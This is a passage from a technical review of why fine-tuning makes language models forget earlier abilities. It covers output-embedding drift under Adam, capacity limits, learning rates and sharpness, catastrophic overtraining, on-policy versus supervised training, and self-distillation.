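In an early analysis of this kind of damage in image classifiers, *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied a network with two linear layers. The first layer turns the input into features, and the second, called the head, turns the features into an answer. Pretraining supplies good features, but the head is added afterward.

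A version with two inputs shows the mechanism. The network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and the correct output is always x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has already set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so setting v to 1 would make every output correct. But v starts at 0, and every training example has x₂ = 0. Gradient descent raises both v and b₁, because both changes improve the output. It can't change b₂, because the gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂. With very small steps, training ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Their product is 1, so the output is correct when x₂ = 0. But when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the output is 0.79 instead of 1.

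The answer that depends on the weight b₂ is wrong even though b₂ never changed, because the head has adapted to features that changed only for the training examples. Training the head alone would have given v = 1 and the right answer for every input. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for any number of inputs, features change only in directions that the training examples cover.

They then tested real image models on ten data sets whose pictures differ from those used in training, such as paintings after training on sketches. Compared with training only the head, training the whole network raised average accuracy on familiar kinds of picture from 83 to 85 per cent but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 66 to 59 per cent. In one test of animal pictures, the features shifted almost as much for the unfamiliar kind (0.0167) as for the familiar kind (0.0188), whereas the linear theory allows no movement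 outside the directions covered in training.

The argument applies only partly to language models, because a base model already has a trained output layer. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with perfect features, starting from a well-fitted output layer removes the damage. Fitting that layer first also helped in practice, raising accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures to 69 per cent. But instruction data may still require the output layer and the layers below it to change together, and any adjustment they make to each other will suit only the fine-tuning text.

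### Tokens that the new data lack

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that in language models, the output layer itself can be where much of the damage happens. This layer has one row of numbers, an output embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its row with h, the network's internal representation of the text so far. If the model gives token t the probability p, the gradient for its row is:

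- (p − 1)h if t is the token that actually comes next
- p h if it is not

Training moves against the gradient, so it pulls the row of the correct token towards h and pushes every other row away. Suppose a model trained mostly on English continues training on Korean. At every position in the Korean text, training pushes the row for "river" slightly away from h, and nothing pulls it back because "river" is never the correct token.

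These pushes matter because most developers use Adam or a close relative, which doesn't make steps proportional to the gradient. It divides the recent average gradient for each weight by the square root of the recent average squared gradient, plus a small constant ε. If a gradient keeps the same sign and size, its size nearly cancels out. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁴ produces a step of almost exactly the learning rate, and a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ still produces 91 per cent of it. The rows for missing tokens therefore drift a long way even when their gradients are very small.

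Han and colleagues trained several models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured forgetting by how much the models' loss rose on English and code. To find where the forgetting came from, they froze one group of weights at a time. Freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31 to 51 per cent in five models, without reducing how well they learned Korean. Freezing the input embeddings with small gradients had almost no effect.

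Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer alone has much the same effect as freezing. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ then produces only a thousandth of a full step, while one of 10⁻⁴ still produces half. In seven of eight models, those with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this change removed 39.4 to 67.9 per cent of forgetting without reducing what they learned. The eighth and smallest model broke down at its chosen learning rate. The range slightly overstates the benefit, because the 410-million-parameter model's figure of 43.8 per cent comes from only three runs. Over six runs, its reduction averaged 32.7 per cent, and two of the six recovered little and also learned less Korean.

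In the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, freezing the output embeddings removed 37 per cent of the forgetting without reducing the new learning. Freezing a group of weights with larger gradients in the body of the network removed 57 per cent, but it also reduced the new learning by 13.5 per cent. The experiments therefore don't show that forgetting happens only in the output embeddings. The shares of forgetting removed by freezing different groups of weights overlap and add up to more than 100 per cent.

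Han and colleagues tried to undo the drift afterwards by removing its main shared component from the rows of missing tokens, but this reversed at most 4.6 per cent of the forgetting. They found that the rest of the change in those rows partly compensated for the shared drift. The similar edit by Palit and colleagues had restored most of the lost facts in OLMo 2 1B, but they applied it to every weight matrix and tested recall of facts, not the loss on general text.

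### From a new language to instruction data

Most instruction sets don't introduce a new language, so it matters how many tokens from the old data are missing from the new data. Han and colleagues measured the share of positions in the old kinds of text whose correct token appears fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the Pythia models, this share was 34 per cent when the new data were mathematics, 56 per cent for code and 63 per cent for Korean. Forgetting increased in the same order. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the loss rose by 0.06, 0.08 and 0.51 nats respectively, although part of the large rise for Korean comes from a higher learning rate.

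They also fine-tuned three models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions, and on its Korean counterpart. The table shows the percentage of forgetting each intervention removed, with the change in learning in brackets.

| Model | Larger ε, English | Larger ε, Korean | Frozen MLPs, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 14.6 (−0.1) | 29.8 (+6.2) | 27.9 (−5.8) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 5.6 (−0.3) | 33.1 (+0.9) | 39.7 (−3.7) |
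| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6.0 (−1.0) | 43.3 (−1.4) | 44.8 (−15.4) |

MLPs are the parts of each layer that process one token's representation at a time. When models were trained on English instructions, the MLPs accounted for much more of the forgetting than the output rows did, and freezing the MLPs made the models learn less. So drift in the output rows is probably a minor cause of forgetting in an English assistant tested in English.

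One-sided gradient updates could matter more for abilities that Han and colleagues did not test. After English instruction tuning, they measured forgetting only on English, code and mathematics, which share many tokens with the instructions. A multilingual model trained only on English instructions would receive the same one-sided updates on its Korean or Greek tokens. This follows from the gradient, but none of these experiments measured it.

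### Is the network simply full?

A different explanation is that the network has run out of storage capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* cites estimates that current architectures can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and tests the idea with a model small enough to fill. The researchers pretrained one copy of a six-million-parameter model on 20 tokens of English and Spanish per parameter, and another on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing each copy's predictions on text it had generated. The first copy improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could improve only by losing some of its English, and the strength of the penalty determined how much it lost.

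Further runs produced the same pattern. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss in Spanish but forgot severely, while a strong penalty kept the small or long-trained models from reaching the target. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, so limited capacity is clearly a cause of forgetting in such models.

A lack of room in the network is not usually the cause of forgetting, though. In one experiment, a two-million-parameter network learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and modular addition, one after another. Ordinary training wiped out each earlier skill. When the network also trained on examples of the earlier tasks that it had generated itself, it kept all four skills, so it must have had room for them in the first run too. As with the weights a and b, a solution that suited every task existed, but training on one task at a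 time didn't find it. Across a range of model sizes, constraining predictions on old text reduced forgetting far more than making the model larger.

Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters. The largest model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which learned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Penalizing changes to its predictions almost eliminated its decline in science and general knowledge, so this model evidently had spare capacity too.

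A rough calculation suggests that ordinary instruction sets take up little of a model's capacity. The one-billion-parameter model of Liu and colleagues had a loss of about 3.3 nats, or 4.8 bits, per token on unseen LIMA examples. An assistant does not need to memorise its demonstrations, but storing all 750,000 tokens of LIMA word for word would take about 3.6 million bits at that rate. The model can hold two billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, so even if it were completely full, it would need to lose less than 0.2 per cent of its contents.

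Capacity is a more serious constraint for small models with very long pretraining. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model was trained on at most about 185 pretraining tokens per parameter, while SmolLM3 had been trained on about 3,700 by the end of midtraining, and *Forgetting in Language Models* cites models with up to 60,000. These ratios are only a proxy for how much a model has to store, because much of the text repeats what it has already learned.

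A lack of capacity also can't explain why larger training steps cause more forgetting. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) trained a toy network with more weights than training examples, so it could fit the new task in many ways. With large steps, the network lost pretrained features that the new task didn't use, but with small steps it fitted the task equally well and stayed closer to its original features.

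## Learning rate and the length of pretraining

Large steps have the same effect in real language models. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Gemma 3 and Hubble) on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations in which people had picked the better of two replies. They trained each model on only the chosen replies, at several learning rates. During training, they recorded the fine-tuning loss and the average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

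All four models lost some accuracy. At any given fine-tuning loss, the runs with higher learning rates had lost more accuracy, so two runs can fit the demonstrations equally well and keep different amounts of the base model's ability. The pattern was less clear with Tülu 3, a broader instruction set, where most of the drop came at the start and accuracy then stayed nearly level. The comparison uses loss on the training examples, so we can't tell from it which learning rate gives better replies to new prompts.

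### How far the internal representations turn

Each layer of a model represents a token as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Over many tokens, these points spread out further in some directions than in others. Rofin and colleagues took the k directions of greatest spread in the base model and the k directions of greatest spread in the fine-tuned model, then measured the angle between the two subspaces:

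mean principal angle = (1/k) Σ arccos σᵢ

The σᵢ are the singular values of Q_base Q_ftᵀ, where the rows of each matrix Q are one model's k directions. If k is 1, the result is the ordinary angle between two lines. The angle is zero when both models use the same subspace and 90 degrees when the subspaces are perpendicular. At equal fine-tuning loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles.

To find out why, the researchers examined individual steps from the first 100. For each step, they measured the loss and the angle at points between the old weights and the new ones. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The loss followed a convex curve, falling most in the first part of the step and least in the last. A longer step therefore turns the representation further for each unit of loss it removes.

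Suppose a step of length s lowers the loss by s − s²/2 and turns the subspace by s degrees. Three steps of length 0.4 and two steps of length 0.8 both lower the loss by 0.96, but the three shorter steps turn the subspace by 1.2 degrees and the two longer steps turn it by 1.6 degrees. This example assumes that each step starts on a similar curve and that the turns add up. In the real runs, the differences between learning rates appeared early in training.

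### Catastrophic overtraining

The harm done by a given learning rate also depends on the base model. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B and fine-tuned them on Anthropic-HH, choosing the best learning rate for each. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored about 3 per cent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of replies to instructions, and about 2 per cent lower on science questions. Its scores were about the same as those of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. They call this catastrophic overtraining, meaning that past some point, more pretraining makes a model worse once someone modifies its weights.

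Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is only weak evidence that larger models don't have the effect, because 3 trillion tokens is about 430 per parameter for this model, compared with about 3,000 for the small one.

The OLMo-1B comparison has a serious confound. All the checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later checkpoint had a lower learning rate as well as more training tokens. To remove this difference, Springer's team pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of C4, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

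They first added random Gaussian noise to these models' weights, without using any fine-tuning data. They measured the damage in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining, while the perplexity of the unmodified models kept falling. Together, these trends produce a U-shaped curve of perplexity against pretraining budget. For example, suppose three pretraining budgets give perplexities of 40, 35 and 33, and the noise adds 2, 4 and 8. The noisy models then have perplexities of 42, 39 and 41, so the middle budget is best. With more noise, the curve turned upwards at a smaller budget.

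Springer and colleagues also prove that such a turning point exists in a simple two-layer linear network, which learns strong patterns first and weak ones later. Learning a pattern of strength σ removes σ² from the loss, but noise of variance γ² adds about 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network. If 2dγ² is 0.5, a pattern of strength 2 removes 4 and adds 1, whereas a pattern of strength 0.2 removes 0.04 and adds 0.1. With noise, learning the late, weak patterns therefore adds more loss than it removes.

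Fine-tuning the small models at a fixed, fairly high learning rate gave the same U-shape. When the researchers instead chose the rate that worked best on each new task, longer pretraining still eventually raised perplexity on C4 after fine-tuning on four of the six datasets. A lower rate could postpone the rise, but the model then learned the new task less well.

### Sharpness and the end of pretraining

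Researchers usually attribute this growing fragility to sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction from the current weights. Formally, sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The sharper the loss, the more a change of a given size to the weights can raise it.

The learning rate limits how sharp a model's loss can become during training. For a loss of λw²/2, where λ is the sharpness, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the weight w by 1 − ηλ at every step. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and training becomes unstable. In many networks, sharpness rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that level. A learning rate of 0.01 therefore limits sharpness to about 200, and a rate of 0.001 raises the limit to about 2,000. Developers usually lower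 the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this improves the base model. On this account, the lower rate also allows the model to settle in a sharper region, where fine-tuning does more damage.

The 2/η rule may not carry over to language models, which are trained with noisy batches and optimisers such as Adam, so Rofin and colleagues tested it on published checkpoints. Calculating exact sharpness takes too much compute for a large model. They estimated it by adding slight noise to the weights and measuring the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. The developers of Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. In both models, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned the SmolLM3 checkpoints,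 forgetting and the angle between subspaces also jumped at that point.

The timing suggests that lowering the learning rate contributes to the jump, but developers often change the data mixture at the same time, which could also contribute. Rofin and colleagues also tested the effect directly by continuing SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decay to zero over the second half. Sharpness was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that a change of training data disturbed it, and they don't claim to have shown causation.

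Better evidence comes from pretraining otherwise similar models with different learning-rate schedules. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, then fine-tuned each model on Tülu 3 data using the learning rate that worked best for it. The table compares the results without decay to the best result from any schedule with decay.

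| Model | Pretraining loss | Average score before SFT | Average score after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B without decay | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B without decay | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |

The models without learning rate decay were worse before fine-tuning and slightly better afterwards. In another experiment, Yano and colleagues pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model at a constant rate, then either lowered the rate during midtraining or kept it constant. Lowering it made the model better after midtraining, but 2.5 points worse after fine-tuning. The models without decay were also in flatter regions of the loss. The scores after fine-tuning combine instruction following with knowledge and truthfulness, so the gains may not come entirely from reduced forgetting.

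Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, targeted sharpness directly with an optimiser called SAM. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient from that point to update the original weights. This favours regions where nearby weights also have a low loss. They pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens, with and without SAM, and fine-tuned them on code to the same fine-tuning loss. Fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 in the ordinary model and 0.1 in the SAM model. SAM also reduced forgetting when the base models had equal pretraining loss, so slower pretraining alone does not explain the benefit.

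An experiment with a larger model had less dramatic results. The team used SAM only for the 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B. The resulting base model scored 42.9 on average, compared with 43.2 for the ordinary recipe. It forgot 31 per cent less after training on one mathematics set, 22 per cent less after another and 35 per cent less after Tülu 3. It did not forget less after training on a set of texts about music.

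These experiments give convincing evidence that sharpness causes forgetting, but the final learning rate can't fully explain why overtraining makes models fragile. All of Springer's small models ended with a rate of zero, yet those pretrained for longer were more fragile. This may be because a gradual decay over 32 times as many tokens includes many more steps at low rates, which gives sharpness more time to rise. If so, both the length and the schedule of pretraining matter, and a long run at a constant rate may do little harm.

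### What a lower fine-tuning rate costs

Most people who fine-tune a model can't change its pretraining, but they can choose a lower learning rate. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three models on about 10,000 medical calculations, each based on a patient's notes and paired with worked reasoning. They measured general ability as the average score on tests of instruction following, school mathematics and Python.

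| Model | Medical, rate 0.000001 | Medical, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5% | 54.6% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 57.8% | 78.4% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9% | 55.1% | 67.3% | 26.6% |

On average, the higher learning rate raised performance on the medical task by 2.4 points and lowered general ability by 31 points. It did not improve Gemma's performance on the medical task.

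Lin, Wang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the rise in the loss on general text. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new data, it has the form

rise in general loss ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where λ is the size of each step in the model's output distribution, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so the limit doesn't fall to zero however low the rate. In the same analysis, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of tokens per example that the model finds improbable. Four times as many such tokens would halve it. This fits another of their experiments, on classifying shopping results, in which models trained only on short labels tolerated a higher rate than models trained on labels with reasoning.

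Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found similar trade-offs with Qwen2.5-7B. When they trained it to use software tools, a lower learning rate with smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but preserved 9.27 more points of the model's earlier abilities. Smaller batches help because they allow more steps in the same number of passes through the data. Much of the forgetting that others had attributed to SFT itself came from settings chosen only for the new task, which matters for comparisons with on-policy training.

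On some tasks, large gains came with larger losses elsewhere. On questions from the American bar exam, the SFT run with the best combined score gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere. Among runs that lost at most 3 points, the best gain was 7.3. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when teaching Galician to Qwen3-4B. A small learning rate cut the average drop on general tests from 14.3 points to 0.7. But judges rated the tuned model's Galician at least as good as the original's in 77.5 per cent of comparisons, compared with 89.0 per cent at the ordinary rate. Both figures count ties in part.

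A harmful learning rate is also hard to spot without testing the model's earlier abilities. Joshi and colleagues tracked the fine-tuning loss and several measures of how far the weights had moved, but none of these distinguished the damaging runs from the others. Testing three earlier abilities (general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests) led them to the same settings as testing all nine.

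### When a lower rate looks worse

In short runs, a lower learning rate can do more apparent damage. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written-out reasoning. Before training, the model scored 64.2 per cent on the instruction-following test IFEval. After one pass through the data, it scored 54.3 per cent at a learning rate of 0.00005 and 40.5 per cent at 0.00001. A second pass at the lower rate raised the score only to 41.6 per cent.

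These runs had equal numbers of passes, whereas Rofin's comparison was at equal fine-tuning loss. The run at the lower rate had also learned less mathematics, scoring 82.2 per cent on a standard test against 90.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues then followed training at the higher rate for eight passes, and averaged the results over three runs:

| Training step | Mathematics | Instruction following | Average length on the instruction test, in tokens |
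|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 64.2% | 3,700 |
| 10 | 79.3% | 59.4% | 4,300 |
| 20 | 68.2% | 35.6% | 28,300 |
| 40 | 88.1% | 45.4% | 14,000 |
| 80 | 90.6% | 58.2% | 8,900 |
| 320 | 94.9% | 65.9% | 4,200 |
| 640 | 95.3% | 68.4% | 3,800 |

At step 20, the average answer was close to the limit of 32,768 tokens. The model had presumably learned to start long reasoning but not to end it, so many answers never reached a final reply. Instruction following later recovered even though the training data contained only mathematics, so the ability can't have been erased.

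The run at the lower rate probably stopped in this dip. One pass takes 80 steps, which at a fifth of the rate move the weights roughly as far as 16 steps at the full rate. Two passes correspond to about 32 full-rate steps. This estimate ignores the rise and fall of the learning rate within each run, but both figures are close to the worst part of the table.

The starting model may matter too. Ren's team started from a base model, which had to learn a new answer format as well as get better at mathematics. Lin, Wang and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions and finish a reply, so training with a low learning rate was less likely to leave the models with a half-learned format.

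More training steps don't guarantee recovery. When Ren and colleagues trained for 640 steps in a single pass, with smaller batches, instruction following ended at 59.8 per cent, still below the base model. It ended at 63.4 per cent when they used the same number of steps for eight passes through an eighth of the examples. Training for 16 passes at a constant learning rate of 0.0001 eventually lowered scores on most tests, including mathematics.

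## Answers from outside and answers sampled from the model

The models in the learning-rate experiments all learned from answers that people or other language models had written. Since 2025, several research groups have argued that using such outside answers is the main reason SFT causes forgetting. They argue that a model changes little when it learns from answers it has just sampled, but can change a lot when it learns from outside answers.

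### The two losses

SFT and reinforcement learning both adjust the log-probability of whole answers:

SFT loss = −E[log π(y | x)], where a demonstrator writes y

RL loss = −E[A(x, y) log π(y | x)], where the model π samples y

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and E is an average over prompts and answers. A is the advantage, which measures how much better an answer scored than the model's other answers to the same prompt. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. In the simplest form of GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If two of five answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the correct answers have an advantage of 0.6 and the wrong ones −0.4. Training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

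The losses differ in where the answers come from and in whether training makes wrong answers less likely. Reinforcement learning can't reinforce an answer the model never samples. If a model gives a solution a probability of one in a million and samples 64 answers per prompt, the solution will almost certainly not be among them, whereas SFT can train on it from the first step.

### Trade-offs between learning and forgetting

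Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, using the same prompts for SFT and reinforcement learning. The SFT answers for mathematics came from DeepSeek-R1 and those for chemistry from GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model only for success, with no penalty for drift. They measured forgetting on six unrelated tests of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and Python.

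Because the results depend so much on the learning rate, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between accuracy on the new task and earlier abilities. With reinforcement learning, the earlier abilities stayed almost level as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT they fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain in accuracy came with a sharp loss of earlier abilities. On the other two tasks, SFT preserved some of the earlier abilities until accuracy on the new task became high. Repeating the SFT runs on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters gave the same kind of trade-off.

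### Drift as a predictor of forgetting

To explain the difference, Shenfeld's team looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. They settled on forward KL, D(base ‖ tuned), averaged over prompts from the new task. This measure is practical because calculating it doesn't require a list of all the model's old abilities.

Most of the evidence comes from a toy task, because reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times. A small three-layer network first learned from 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then trained further on digits alone. Forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The digit task was to name any digit with the same parity as the one pictured, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. One version of SFT labeled every even digit 0 and every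 odd digit 1, while another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity.

The two sets of labels led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against drift, the results from both sets and from reinforcement learning fell on a single curve. The table lists several possible predictors of forgetting in the toy task and how much of the variation in forgetting a quadratic curve fitted to each one explains.

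| Predictor, toy task only | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL from the original network | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, weighted by their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute changes in weights | 0.34 |

Forward KL gave an R² of 0.71 for the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates of drift and accuracy. They may be right, but the near-perfect relation holds only for a tiny image classifier.

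A third factor, such as a high learning rate, could also produce a correlation by increasing both drift and forgetting. The team therefore calculated "oracle" labels for the digits, which give the right parity with as little drift as possible. These labels preserve the network's relative probabilities for the correct answers. If the network assigns 8 three times the probability of 2 for some picture, then 8 is three times as common among that picture's labels. SFT on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In a further test, SFT on data from a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off.

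These two results show that off-policy training does not have to cause more forgetting, and with the right labels it can cause less. On this account, forgetting depends on the distribution of answers the model ends up learning, and sampling from the model happens to lead to one close to its original distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why drift on the new task disrupts old abilities. In their toy network, however, training steps with larger KL changes pointed more in the direction that raises the loss on clothing, which fits the account of conflicting gradients.

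### On-policy data or negative examples

Reinforcement learning might also forget less because it pushes wrong answers down. Shenfeld's team separated the two explanations with four methods on the chemistry task:

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| From outside | SFT | SimPO |

In 1–0 REINFORCE, the model samples answers and trains on the correct ones. SimPO, a preference method, raises the probability of a correct answer relative to an incorrect one. The two on-policy methods, which train on the model's own answers, had similar trade-offs between accuracy and drift, as did the two methods that train on outside answers. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy with much less drift, so negative examples don't explain the difference, at least on this task.

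### Why the model's own correct answers are close by

An invented example shows why sampling keeps drift low. A model gives a wrong answer, A, with probability 0.6, and two correct answers, B and C, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. All three training targets below are perfectly correct.

| Training target | A | B | C | D(target ‖ base), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, with the wrong ones removed | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
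| A demonstrator who always writes B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| A demonstrator who always writes C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the first row always has the smallest KL. Let p be the base model's distribution, S the set of correct answers, and q any distribution over S. Then

D(q ‖ p) = D(q ‖ p restricted to S) − ln p(S)

The last term, here −ln 0.4 = 0.92 nats, is unavoidable if q excludes wrong answers. The other term is zero only if q keeps the base model's proportions among the correct answers. If a demonstrator always writes C, this term is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, even though the answers are no more accurate.

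With a reward of 0 or 1, each policy-gradient step moves the model towards its own answer distribution with the wrong answers removed. Repeated steps lead to the closest fully correct distribution if the family of possible models has a certain convex structure, which neural networks generally lack. The proof also concerns reverse KL, but forward KL predicted forgetting better. Forward KL is infinite for every row of the table because all three targets give A zero probability. If every target instead gave A the same tiny probability, keeping the base model's proportions of B and C would minimise forward KL as well.

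### How recent the model's answers must be

The lemma suggests an alternative to reinforcement learning that takes less compute. A developer could sample answers from the base model once, discard the wrong ones and run ordinary SFT on the rest. Chen and colleagues tested this as "Self-SFT", alongside GRPO and alongside SFT on correct answers from the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. These are the results for their two larger models, in percentage points, with the loss averaged over the other tasks. A negative loss is an improvement.

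| Model and new task | SFT: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Some of the SFT losses are too large to be explained by a gradual loss of knowledge. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate in a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6 per cent to zero. The released Countdown demonstrations contain no reasoning, so the model had probably learned to answer everything in the style of a short arithmetic solution.

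Self-SFT still caused a lot of forgetting. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points on the other tasks after training on its own initial answers to MMLU, 11.9 after training on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers and 0.5 after GRPO. This result fits poorly with the lemma, because the initial model's correct answers are samples from exactly the distribution with the smallest KL. A likely reason is that the model sees at most five answers per prompt and trains on them twice, so it can overfit to those answers instead of learning the full distribution. Models trained on fresh answers, sampled at the start of each pass through the data, reached at least about the same accuracy as SFT with little or no forgetting. Full reinforcement learning may therefore be unnecessary if the answers are recent.

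Drift predicted forgetting less well in this study. The correlation between forward KL and the loss on other tasks was 0.52 across models, methods and tasks, so a linear fit would explain about a quarter of the variation. In the MMLU example, Self-SFT produced less drift than SFT (3.0 against 9.2) but more forgetting. Chen and colleagues estimated KL from only 100 examples. The figures for Countdown were also far larger than those for the other tasks, so pooling the tasks may hide a closer relation within each one. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat the KL relation as a general law.

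Chen and colleagues also had to explain why reinforcement learning preserves old abilities when its usual description suggests the opposite. The SFT objective, D(target ‖ tuned), penalises a model for missing any part of the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises D(tuned ‖ target), which allows a model to cover one part and leave out the rest. They simulated both with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was itself a single bell curve, the SFT objective preserved slightly more, losing 0.64 of the overlap with the old curve, compared with 0.70 for the reinforcement-learning objective. When the model had two bell curves, the result reversed. The reinforcement-learning objective moved the second curve to the new target and left the first largely in place, whereas SFT took probability from the first and lost 0.12 of the overlap. When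 the researchers moved the target further away, the reinforcement-learning objective began to cause forgetting too.

### Self-distillation from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but many fine-tuning sets contain only demonstrations. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which learns from demonstrations while training on the model's own text. It works as follows:

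1. The model, as the student, reads the prompt and writes an answer.
2. A second copy, the teacher, reads the same prompt together with the demonstration.
3. At every position in the student's answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If x is the prompt, y\* the demonstration and ŷ the student's answer, the loss is

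E[ Σₜ D( teacher(· | x, y\*, ŷ₁…ŷₜ₋₁) ‖ student(· | x, ŷ₁…ŷₜ₋₁) ) ]

The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher changes slowly. The SDFT paper gives the KL divergence in the opposite direction, but its authors later told Joshi and colleagues that their experiments used the direction given above.

Suppose a demonstration balances a chemical equation one way and the student starts another way. SFT would train the student on the demonstration's wording. In SDFT, the teacher already has the result and can raise the probability of tokens that lead to it from the student's partial answer. The student can keep its own wording as long as the teacher also assigns high probability to it.

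Other methods keep the outside answers but reduce the mismatch. A variant of SFT by Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), cited by Joshi and colleagues, trains on low-perplexity tokens, to which the model already assigns fairly high probability. This should limit how much unfamiliar wording changes the model, although an improbable token may sometimes be exactly what the training should teach.

### Tuning SFT for both goals

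Carefully chosen settings had prevented much of the forgetting caused by SFT, so Joshi's team compared it with SDFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each method, they chose the learning rate and batch size with the highest sum of two numbers, the gain on the new task and the change in average score on nine earlier abilities. They gave SDFT twice as many candidate runs because it also has a setting for how fast the teacher changes.

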